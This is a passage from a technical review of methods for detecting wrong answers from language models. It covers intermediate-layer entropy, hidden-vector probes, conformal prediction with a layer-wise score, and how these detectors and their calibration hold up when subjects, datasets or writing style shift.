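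The early peaks are the best evidence here that intermediate entropy contains information about correctness that the output entropy lacks. If the entropy at layer 11 added no such information, it could not rank answers better than the best possible use of the output entropy. It may still add nothing to the full final distribution, which contains far more information than its entropy.

The earliest peaks also probably have little to do with the model's knowledge. Logit-lens readouts at layer 1 or 2 are often unreliable, and entropy there may reflect how the answer is worded. HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 come with ready-made labels, and wording could well differ between their two classes. A classifier given only the words of the question and answer would test this.

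The TriviaQA and HotpotQA results allow a partial version of the added-value test. For Qwen and Llama, the best single layer is the last one, so its AUROC is that of the output entropy. The paper also reports linear probes that received entropies from all layers:

| Model and dataset | Output entropy alone | Residual-stream entropies, all layers | All three entropies, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
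| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.760 | 0.799 | 0.875 |

Using the residual stream's entropy at every earlier layer alongside output entropy raises AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.039. Adding the entropies of the attention and feed-forward updates raises it by another 0.03 to 0.08. So in these four cases, most of the gain over output entropy comes from readouts that are not next-token predictions.

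In the main runs, the neural network outperformed the linear probe on the residual stream's entropies, reaching 0.854 and 0.912 for Llama and 0.763 and 0.888 for Qwen. But the network had more freedom to fit each entropy, and the paper doesn't report results for a network trained on the output entropy alone. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the network rather than the earlier layers.

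The main weakness of this comparison is that its baseline is a single number. The top probability, the probabilities of individual answer tokens, and the gap between the top logits might account for some or all of the gain. The answers also have the authorship problem described in the previous section. MICE, the tool-call detector, had a fairer design, but its layer features were not entropies.

The best depth also depends on what one is trying to detect. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (*What Intermediate Layers Know*, 2026) found that trends in entropy across a prompt's tokens separate harmful from benign prompts best at middle depth and less well at the last layer. However, their labels mark the type of prompt, not whether an answer is correct.

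### Why hidden vectors are not evidence for entropy

Probes on hidden vectors sometimes beat output measures by a wide margin. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained linear probes on eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which pairs correct answers with common misconceptions. The team fed each answer to the model using teacher forcing and read the hidden vector at the last token. For four of the models, they compared the probe with three output measures:

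| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Hidden-vector probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. On misconceptions, all three output measures are close to chance, probably because a model that has learned a misconception produces it with as much confidence as a fact.

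On ordinary questions, the gap between P(True) and the hidden-vector method, which compares an answer's vector with the average vectors for right and wrong answers, nearly disappears. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and fact checking, while the hidden-vector method scored 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore don't claim that internal signals are better in general. On TruthfulQA, however, the hidden-vector method scored 0.93 and P(True) scored 0.48. (The table gives P(True) 0.64 for the same model and dataset, but both figures are far below the hidden-vector score.)

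The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. An unsupervised method that uses hidden vectors scored between 0.54 and 0.85 on the same four models. Labels therefore seem to account for part of the probe's advantage over the output measures, especially in the GPT-2 models.

The TruthfulQA result does not support intermediate entropy. Entropy at a given layer is a function of the hidden vector, so if it predicts correctness, a sufficiently flexible probe on that vector can too. But a probe can predict correctness even when entropy doesn't, because entropy reduces the whole vector to one number.

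Decoded entropy can lose all the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the layer-20 vector is (1, 3, 0) for every right answer and (−1, 3, 0) for every wrong answer. A linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly by the sign of the first component. If the unembedding ignores that component and the normalization divides by the vector's length, both groups have the same decoded distribution and the same entropy, so the AUROC of entropy is 0.5.

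The findings of Cho and colleagues are at least compatible with this picture. The difference between right and wrong answers was mostly a shift in the average vector, within a subspace of two to eight dimensions. Such a shift need not make the decoded distribution wider or narrower. They also mention that probes trained on stand-ins for entropy, instead of on correctness, failed to separate right from wrong answers. One could settle the matter by decoding the same vectors with a logit lens and testing whether the entropies improve on the output measures.

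### Programs that fail with confidence

The output distribution leaves much room for improvement on computer code. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write short Python programs, then ran each program against a set of tests. They measured how well 17 uncertainty scores identified the programs that failed.

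Output entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 on HumanEval+ and 0.52 to 0.63 on MBPP+. The best of the 17 scores in each case reached only 0.60 to 0.70, and no score was consistently the best. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, two of the models gave their failing programs higher average token probabilities than their passing ones. For both models, none of the programs in the most certain tenth passed.

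Whether a program works depends on what it does as a whole, but token probabilities measure only how predictable each piece of text is. In one of the paper's examples, a program is supposed to check whether any two numbers in a list are close in value, but it compares only numbers that are next to each other in the list. Every line is ordinary Python, so the tokens should be easy to predict, and the model's average confidence across them was similar to its average for a correct solution.

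Averaging over a whole program could hide a few uncertain tokens, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least probable 10% of tokens in each program. On HumanEval+, these tokens were somewhat less probable in failing programs than in passing ones, but the two groups of programs overlapped heavily. On BigCodeBench, the two models that were more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones showed the same pattern even at these tokens.

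An exploratory analysis in the same paper found that the hidden states of passing and failing programs differ in ways that token confidence does not reveal, but it did not measure entropy at intermediate layers. If no layer gives weight to comparing all the pairs of numbers, the earlier layers may be no more uncertain than the output. Intermediate entropy could help only with failures where earlier layers gave some weight to a better continuation than the one the model produced.

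## Conformal prediction with a layer-wise score

A score can rank answers well without giving a threshold for trusting them. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set that threshold. It returns a set of answers that contains a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 80 percent of the time, rather than a single answer with a confidence. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds such sets from LI, the layer-by-layer drop in token loss described earlier, and tests them on subjects that differ from those in the calibration set.

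### From scores to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits the question badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
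2. Compute this score for the correct answer to each of n calibration questions.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.90, and the permitted error rate is 20 percent. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. If a model gives "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.50, "hydrogen chloride" 0.45 and "chlorine" 0.05, the three answers score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95. The set contains the first two because their scores are below the threshold.

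If the model instead gives "hydrogen gas" 0.98, the set contains only that answer and is wrong. The method allows this because it limits how often sets fail, but not how confident the model is when they do.

In split conformal prediction, the score function must not depend on the calibration examples (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A trained probe therefore needs one group of labelled answers for training and another for calibration. LI needs no training, so all the labelled examples can be used for calibration.

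### Why the guarantee holds

Add the score of the new question's correct answer to the nine calibration scores, which makes ten. Suppose the ten examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they come. Independent draws from one population have this property. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is at or below the threshold if it is among the eight lowest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. (Ties can only raise this.) In general,

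P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of random noise would satisfy it, although the sets would be useless. Returning every possible answer would also satisfy it. Researchers therefore report both the average set size and the miscoverage, which is the share of questions whose set has no correct answer. A better score gives smaller sets at the same miscoverage.

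The size of a prediction set can itself be a signal of reliability. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. In every subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small.

The guarantee holds only on average over questions. A method allowed a 20 percent error rate could cover every easy question and fail on the hardest fifth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the data.

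### When the test questions come from another subject

The step about ranks fails when the subject changes. If the calibration questions are about psychology and the new ones are about mathematics, where the model is weaker, correct answers to the new questions tend to have higher scores, so the new score is more likely to rank ninth or tenth. The method still returns sets, and nothing in them reveals the problem.

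Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, and got about 83 percent coverage against a target of 90. Coverage was closer to the target for related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, found a far worse case on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a threshold set on psychology questions to keep miscoverage to 28 percent led to 83 percent miscoverage on mathematics questions.

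Coverage can fail even when the calibration and test questions come from the same source. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature, which controls how sharp the output distribution is, and the numerical precision of the weights. With a target of 90 percent, the average coverage of eight small models on MMLU-Pro was 90.2 percent when the settings matched those used for calibration. It fell to 63.9 percent when they differed, and to 50.8 percent with the worst choice of calibration settings. The scores must be exchangeable, and they depend on how the model is run as well as on the questions.

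Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the damage. For the standard method,

lost coverage ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after swapping the new example with calibration example i. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter bound by using Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions.

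This limit depends on the questions only through their scores. If correct answers score about the same in mathematics and psychology, little coverage is lost, even though the two subjects' questions may have almost no words in common. This is the best theoretical reason to look for a score that changes less between subjects.

Another way to handle a change of subject is to keep the same score but reweight the calibration examples. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones, then give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. This made coverage on MMLU more reliable, but it needs a batch of prompts from the new domain.

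*SConU* declines to answer some questions instead. It computes the entropy of the model's answers to each new question and counts how many calibration questions have an entropy at least as high. If very few do, it treats the new question as an outlier and returns nothing. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only the calibration questions whose prediction sets contain the right answer. In the psychology-to-mathematics case, the basic filter reduced miscoverage from 83 to 15 percent among the questions that remained. But because the filter removes only questions with unusually high entropy, it keeps those the model answers confidently but wrongly.

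### Scoring answers with LI

Wang, Kuang and colleagues leave the conformal procedure unchanged and replace the score. Their method, Layerwise CP, scores the answers to a question as follows:

1. Sample several answers from the model: 50 for MMLU-Pro, 20 for questions with four options, and 10 for open questions. Group the answers that match or have the same meaning.
2. Compute LI for each sampled answer. Kim and colleagues measured how much a passage helps to predict the question. Here, LI measures how much the question helps to predict the answer, summed over all layers.
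3. Rescale LI within the question, so that the lowest value among the samples becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Average the rescaled LI over all samples that give the same answer.
5. Combine this average with the answer's frequency, the share of samples that gave it:

reliability = 0.5 × rescaled LI + 0.5 × frequency

The nonconformity score is one minus this reliability. Suppose ten samples for the hydrochloric acid question give three different answers, with these invented LI values:

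| Answer | Samples | LI | Rescaled LI | Reliability | Nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen gas | 7 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Hydrogen chloride | 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chlorine | 1 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Ranking by frequency alone would put "hydrogen gas" first. LI moves the correct answer, "hydrogen chloride", ahead, and with a threshold of 0.45 the prediction set would contain only that answer. If LI had been higher for "hydrogen gas", it would have strengthened the error.

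In the multiple-choice tests, the formula can give a unanimous answer a much lower reliability than an answer with 49 of 50 votes. Each answer is a single letter, and all samples of one letter have the same LI. If all 50 samples agree, the highest and lowest LI are therefore equal, the rescaled value is 0, and the answer's reliability is only 0.50. If one sample differs, the majority answer's reliability is 0.99 when its LI is higher than the other answer's and 0.49 when it is lower, however small the difference.

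Equal weights also don't give LI and frequency equal influence. When the samples contain exactly two letters, the one with the higher LI always has a reliability above 0.5 and the other below 0.5. LI alone therefore determines their order, even when the letter with the lower LI was sampled 49 times and the other once.

### When no sample is correct

A set built from sampled answers cannot contain an answer that the model never produced. Layerwise CP keeps calibration questions of this kind and gives them an infinite score. If m of the N calibration questions have no correct sample, the lowest error rate that the method can promise is about

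m / (N + 1)

In the example with nine calibration questions, one such failure puts the floor at 0.1, and the eighth smallest score is still finite. Two failures put it at 0.2, equal to the permitted error, and the eighth smallest score is now infinite. The method then returns every sampled answer and can still miss the correct one. (Strictly, a finite threshold requires an error rate of at least (m + 1)/(N + 1), which makes little difference with hundreds of questions.)

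Some older methods drop these questions from the calibration set. This makes the threshold look better than it is, because similar questions will still come up when the model is used.

The floor can be high. *SConU* calculated it for each MMLU-Pro subject and found a maximum of 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it ranged from 0.015 in psychology to 0.164 in chemistry. Lowering the floor requires more samples, a different way of sampling or a better model, rather than a better score.

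### Results across subjects

The main test calibrates on one MMLU-Pro subject and tests on another. The table gives the averages for SConU-Pro first and Layerwise CP second:

| Model | Miscoverage | Average set size | Size-stratified miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.153 → 0.128 | 2.31 → 1.91 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.145 → 0.120 | 2.18 → 1.82 | 0.214 → 0.189 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.136 → 0.110 | 2.03 → 1.68 | 0.203 → 0.178 |
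| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 → 0.114 | 2.10 → 1.74 | 0.208 → 0.183 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.148 → 0.123 | 2.24 → 1.87 | 0.218 → 0.221 |
| **Average** | 0.144 → 0.119 | 2.17 → 1.80 | 0.213 → 0.194 |

Layerwise CP reduced both miscoverage and set size in all five models. Any method can reduce miscoverage by returning larger sets, so the drop in both suggests that the layer-wise score ranks correct answers higher. Set size fell most on difficult transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering.

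The last column shows how badly coverage fails within groups of questions sorted by set size. This failure got slightly worse for Vicuna-13B, so better average coverage did not mean better coverage at every set size.

These results do not restore the coverage guarantee, as Wang and colleagues state. Their proof assumes exchangeability, which a change of subject breaks. They don't state which permitted error rate the table uses. If it was 0.1, the average miscoverage of 0.119 is still too high. If it was 0.2 or 0.3, both methods met it on average, although they may have exceeded it for some pairs of subjects.

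It is also unclear whether the SConU-Pro baseline used its filter. In the original *SConU* experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SConU-Pro had an average set size of 1 on the questions it kept, and mostly zero miscoverage, when the calibration subject was psychology or biology. For other calibration subjects, *SConU* reports only that the sets became much smaller. The table above gives SConU-Pro an average set size of 2.10 and a miscoverage of 0.140 across subjects, which may or may not be consistent with those results. Wang and colleagues say that all methods used the same candidate answers and the same conformal procedure, which suggests that they turned off the filter. If so, the baseline lacks the part that distinguishes SConU-Pro. If the filter was on for the baseline only, the two methods were evaluated on different questions, and their averages are not comparable.

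### Results within one dataset

When the calibration and test questions come from the same dataset, the gains are smaller. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the permitted error rate was 0.3:

| Model | Method | Miscoverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Entropy | 0.246 | 1.84 |
| | SConU-Pro | 0.232 | 1.70 |
| | Layerwise CP | 0.226 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy | 0.240 | 1.76 |
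| | SConU-Pro | 0.227 | 1.64 |
| | Layerwise CP | 0.221 | 1.58 |

On MedMCQA, Layerwise CP reduced miscoverage by only 0.006 compared with SConU-Pro. Elsewhere in the paper, Layerwise CP has a miscoverage of 0.242 and 0.237 for the same two models, dataset and error rate. The comparison with SConU-Pro used 35 percent of the questions for calibration, while the paper's default is 50 percent. If this explains why the Layerwise CP results differ, the choice of split matters more than the choice of score.

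Miscoverage was also lower than expected, averaging 0.237 on MMLU-Pro and 0.242 on MedMCQA across five models when the permitted rate α was 0.3. With exchangeable data and few ties, it should lie between α − 1/(n + 1) and α, which is a narrow range for hundreds of calibration questions. The basic method in *SConU* came close to the permitted rate, with miscoverage of 0.300 for one model on health questions. Ties could explain part of the shortfall, since all unanimous correct answers have the same score of 0.5. Miscoverage this far below the permitted rate usually means that the sets are larger than necessary.

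Layerwise CP had mixed results on open questions, again with a permitted error rate of 0.3. On TriviaQA, it lowered miscoverage from 0.215 to 0.192 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.209 to 0.187 for Llama-3.1-8B, and reduced the average set size by 0.32 for both models. On CoQA, it reduced the average set size by 0.33, but miscoverage rose slightly, from 0.223 to 0.226 for Qwen and from 0.220 to 0.221 for Llama.

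Set sizes for open questions also depend on how a method groups answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, removing answers that repeated another's meaning cut the average set size in *SConU* from 8.77 to 1.05. Comparisons of set size are therefore meaningful only when the grouping is identical.

### Do the earlier layers make the difference?

The score in these tests is half LI and half answer frequency, so the results don't show how much LI contributes. The appendices contain proofs, a summary of the algorithm, an information-theoretic interpretation and larger versions of the charts, but no test of LI alone, frequency alone or the final layer alone.

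If the filter was off, the cross-subject baseline may be close to a frequency-only score, because *SConU* used only frequency in its own cross-subject tests. The improvement would then be evidence that LI adds something to frequency, but it wouldn't show that the gain comes from the earlier layers.

Restricted to the last layer, LI becomes

log p(answer, given the question) − log p(answer, without the question)

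This difference may be useful even without intermediate layers, because it corrects for answers that the model favours regardless of the question. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.5 with or without the question, but the question raises the probability of "C" from 0.1 to 0.3. "A" is still more probable, but the difference is 0 for "A" and 1.6 bits for "C", so ranking by the difference puts "C" first.

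Comparing four scores on the same candidate answers would separate these effects:

- frequency alone
- frequency and the final log-probability
- frequency and the final-layer difference
- frequency and the difference summed over all layers

Only the difference between the last two would show what the earlier layers add. The closest existing evidence is Kim and colleagues' comparison of LI with a last-layer probe, described earlier, but it was about answerability and gave mixed results.

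Little direct evidence supports the equal weighting. Wang and colleagues take it from *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (2025), where the best balance between frequency and an internal signal was close to 1:1. But that signal was the consistency of the model's internal representations across responses, not LI. In *SConU*, changing the balance between output probability and frequency had little effect. On MedMCQA without the filter, size-stratified miscoverage was 0.358 with probability alone, 0.357 with an equal mix and 0.354 with frequency alone.

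### What rescaling keeps and discards

Part of the cross-subject improvement may come from rescaling LI within each question. Suppose LI is 40 for correct answers and 30 for wrong ones in the calibration subject, but 15 and 5 in the test subject. A threshold of 35 on raw LI separates correct from wrong answers in the first subject but rejects every answer in the second. After rescaling, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0 in both subjects, so a single threshold works for both.

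Barber and colleagues' result gives a smaller limit on lost coverage when a score changes less between subjects. Rescaling LI can reduce this change if it removes differences in scale without hiding changes in how well LI ranks the answers. Rescaling doesn't help if wrong answers have the highest LI in the new subject. Frequency, the other half of the score, has no such correction, and correct answers will probably be less frequent in a harder subject.

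Rescaling discards the overall level of LI. Values of 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do values of 40, 20 and 0. In the first case, the question barely helps the model predict any of the answers, which could mean that all of them are guesses. Kim and colleagues used such differences between questions to detect unanswerable ones. After rescaling, only the frequencies can show that a question is unusually difficult.

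Rescaled values also depend on which other answers the model produces. Two answers with LI values of 10 and 9 become 1 and 0. If a third answer has an LI of −90, the first two become 1 and 0.99. One absurd answer can therefore move a plausible answer from the bottom of the scale to nearly the top.

Wang and colleagues do not report how much the scores of correct answers differ between subjects. Measuring this for raw LI, rescaled LI and frequency would show whether rescaling makes the score more stable or whether the improvement comes from something else.

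## When inputs differ from the data the readout was fitted on

A change of subject can ruin a detector's threshold even when its score still ranks answers well. The threshold is one of four parts that can fail on new inputs:

| Part | How it fails | Does a training-free score avoid the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | The decoded distributions misrepresent what the model is computing | Only partly: a logit lens has nothing fitted, but it can still be inaccurate |
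| Link between entropy and error | Wrong answers no longer have higher entropy than right ones | No |
| Probe weights | The learned combination of features no longer separates right from wrong answers | Yes |
| Threshold | Scores rise or fall for right and wrong answers alike | No |

The logit-lens entropy at one layer is a training-free score. It has no probe weights, but someone still has to choose the layer and the threshold, usually with labelled examples.

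Suppose this entropy is 0.5 nats for every correct answer and 1.5 for every wrong one, so a threshold of 1.0 separates them. In a new subject, the values are 2.5 for correct answers and 3.5 for wrong ones. AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold flags every answer. A few labelled examples are enough to correct the threshold to 3.0. In another subject, the values are 1.5 for correct answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, so the original threshold flags only the correct answers and AUROC is 0. If the entropy is 1.0 for all answers, it contains no information about errors, and no new threshold will help.

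The lens may be the least affected of the four parts when inputs change, although the evidence comes from a change of model. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used it, without more training, on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from the model's output on general text, and did not differ significantly on chat conversations. But both lenses were trained on the same kind of text, so the test doesn't show how well a lens trained mostly on English prose would work on Yoruba or computer code.

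### Probe weights on new data

Probes on hidden vectors often fail on new data because their weights no longer fit. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, where their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing. The same kind of probe fitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden vectors therefore did contain the information, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one learned from TruthfulQA, with a cosine of 0.08 between them.

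For example, suppose each answer is represented by a vector with two components. In one dataset, right answers have the vector (1, 0) and wrong answers have (−1, 0), so a probe fitted on it learns to use only the first component. In a second dataset, right answers have (0, 1) and wrong answers have (0, −1). The two classes are just as far apart as before, but the first component is always 0, so the probe gives every answer the same score.

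*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also found perpendicular directions on different datasets. The paper suggests that each type of hallucination has its own direction, and that the effect is not purely an artefact of the datasets. Training on several datasets together improved AUROC by only 0.3 to 5.2 points for the GPT-2 models that Cho and colleagues tested.

A high score on familiar data doesn't rule out this failure, and layers that score equally well on that data can behave in opposite ways on new data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false factual statements, and they were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated versions of the same statements, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they reversed true and false. Probes at middle layers handled negation well.

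Studies disagree about how much rewording matters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements to make them less like pre-training text while keeping their meaning. It concludes that the internal difference between true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to that text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register (the level of formality or technicality) did little harm to probes on medical questions. Switching to a different question collection did much more harm, even when both collections came from medical exams.

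### Entropy probes on a new dataset

Entropy could transfer better than hidden vectors because it has the same definition on every dataset and doesn't depend on a direction. *TriLens* tested this by training its detector on one of its four question-answering sets and testing it on another, in all twelve combinations. It did the same for ICR Probe and SAPLMA. The mean AUROCs were:

| Detector | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset | Loss |
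|---|---|---|---|
| *TriLens* | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.059 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.087 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.100 |

The entropy detector lost the least and had the highest AUROC in every combination, never falling below 0.79. Its average on new datasets was slightly higher than ICR Probe's average on data it was trained on. Training on TriviaQA gave the lowest average on the other three datasets, 0.826, and training on SQuAD2.0 gave the highest, 0.863.

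But the four datasets are quite alike. All consist of English questions with fairly short answers, three supply supporting text, and the team balanced each one between right and wrong answers. These tests therefore don't cover a change of language, a move to long answers or code, or a change in how often the model is wrong. *TriLens* describes the result as a diagnostic, not evidence of universal generalization.

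It is surprising that SQuAD2.0 works as a training set, since its labels mark whether a question is answerable. The detector may have learned a general sign of unsupported answers, or it may have learned to recognize answers the model wouldn't have written itself. In the second case, it could transfer well between benchmarks and still miss the model's own confident errors.

The comparison also has no probe that uses only the output distribution, so although the entropy features transfer, the results don't show that the intermediate layers are responsible. They also don't show that a threshold set on one dataset would work on another.

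### Comparing every pair of layers

In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) also tested transfer, but between datasets that differ much more. They trained detectors on one task and tested them on others, including trivia, school mathematics, film-review sentiment and working out which person a pronoun refers to.

Their method also reduces the hidden vectors to a small set of numbers. It applies softmax directly to the components of each layer's vector instead of using the logit lens, so the distribution is over a few thousand vector components and not over tokens. It then computes the KL divergence between every pair of layers, in both directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, this gives 1,024 numbers. A set of decision trees uses them to predict whether the answer is right.

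The comparison was with a linear probe on hidden vectors. One measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards a detector for finding many cases of interest with few false alarms. The other was a Brier score, defined here as one minus the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table gives the method's lead over the probe in percentage points:

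| Model | AUPRC, same task | AUPRC, new task | Brier, same task | Brier, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The probe ranks answers slightly better than the method on the task it was trained on, and slightly worse on new ones. This fits the idea that raw vectors let a probe learn details specific to one task. The method's ranking gains on new tasks are small, though. ACT-ViT, a more powerful neural network detector that takes in activations from all layers and tokens, beat the method in three of the four transfers on which Badash and colleagues compared them.

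The large Brier gain for Llama shows how poor the probe's probabilities were on new tasks, but not that the new method's were good. A further test on Qwen3-14B suggests that they may not have been. The team trained both detectors on the normal model, then tested them on a version that stores each weight in four bits. Over five datasets, the new method had a better average AUPRC than the probe (0.820 against 0.800) but a worse average Brier score (0.370 against 0.317, where lower is better).

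A detector that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so both sets of probabilities were much worse than that constant prediction. The high AUPRC suggests that the ranking was still good, although random guessing can also reach a high AUPRC when most cases belong to the class of interest. If the ranking was still good, the detector would need a new conversion from scores to probabilities but not new features.

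### News articles in a different style

A change of style can make a model's answers less accurate than guessing while its confidence stays high. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake. The test articles came from PolitiFact (90 articles), GossipCop and LUN (about 1,500 each). The models answered A or B, and the meaning of each letter varied between articles. The team decoded every layer with the logit lens and recorded each layer's top token and its probability.

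On the original articles, all three models showed the late confidence correction that Joshi and colleagues had found on MMLU. The team then used two kinds of rewritten article, produced by a language model:

- In the publisher test, fake articles imitated CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones imitated two tabloids, the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The four pairings gave four test sets.
- In the tone test, every article, real or fake, had an objective, a neutral, a sensational and an emotionally charged version.

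The table gives the results at the last layer. The average accuracy under the publisher rewrites appears as a share of the original accuracy, and the last three columns give changes in ECE:

| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy on worst publisher set | Average share of accuracy kept | ECE, publisher rewrites | ECE, objective and neutral | ECE, sensational and emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
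| Llama-3-8B, PolitiFact | 0.744 | 0.333 | 0.604 | +0.266 | +0.027 | +0.355 |
| Llama-3-8B, LUN | 0.869 | 0.371 | 0.559 | +0.319 | −0.016 | +0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B, GossipCop | 0.596 | 0.328 | 0.616 | +0.278 | −0.026 | +0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PolitiFact | 0.767 | 0.322 | 0.565 | +0.353 | +0.042 | +0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LUN | 0.887 | 0.407 | 0.601 | +0.333 | +0.100 | +0.404 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GossipCop | 0.623 | 0.314 | 0.581 | +0.269 | −0.002 | +0.239 |
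| Mistral-7B, PolitiFact | 0.744 | 0.367 | 0.694 | +0.255 | +0.064 | +0.247 |
| Mistral-7B, LUN | 0.773 | 0.403 | 0.654 | +0.254 | +0.078 | +0.262 |
| Mistral-7B, GossipCop | 0.585 | 0.357 | 0.691 | +0.228 | +0.018 | +0.216 |

The publisher rewrites reduced accuracy to between 56% and 69% of its original value and raised ECE by 0.23 to 0.35. In all nine cases, accuracy on the worst test set was significantly below the chance level of 0.5. In the tone test, objective and neutral rewrites did little harm. The smallest rise in ECE from sensational and emotional rewrites was more than twice the largest rise from objective and neutral ones.

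Singh and colleagues suggest that the sensational rewrites all sound alarmist, which makes every article look fake. A model that called every article fake would be right half the time on a balanced set. That accuracy is 0.58 times Llama's original accuracy on LUN, which matches the low end of the 0.58 to 0.83 range they report for these rewrites.

Accuracy also depended on which tabloid was imitated. On LUN, Llama's accuracy was about 0.37 on the two sets that imitate the *National Enquirer* and about 0.59 on the two that imitate *The Sun*. If sets with the same reputable publisher contain the same disguised fakes, the difference comes entirely from the real articles. With equal numbers of real and fake articles, accuracy on the real ones would then be about 44 percentage points lower in the style of the *National Enquirer* than in the style of *The Sun*.

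### Whether an earlier layer would have warned

Under the publisher rewrites, accuracy in the upper layers stayed at or below chance while confidence stayed near 0.95. The study didn't measure entropy, but when the top probability is 0.95, entropy is only about 0.8 nats even if the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over 128,000 tokens. It therefore seems unlikely that checking entropy a few layers before the output would have revealed the low accuracy.

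Confidence read from an earlier layer might have been higher. Average confidence can exceed average accuracy by at most the ECE. For Llama on LUN, accuracy under the rewrites averaged about 0.49 and ECE about 0.34, so confidence at the output averaged at most 0.82. The 0.95 figure must therefore describe layers before the last, at least for this model. The late correction apparently still lowered confidence, but by far too little.

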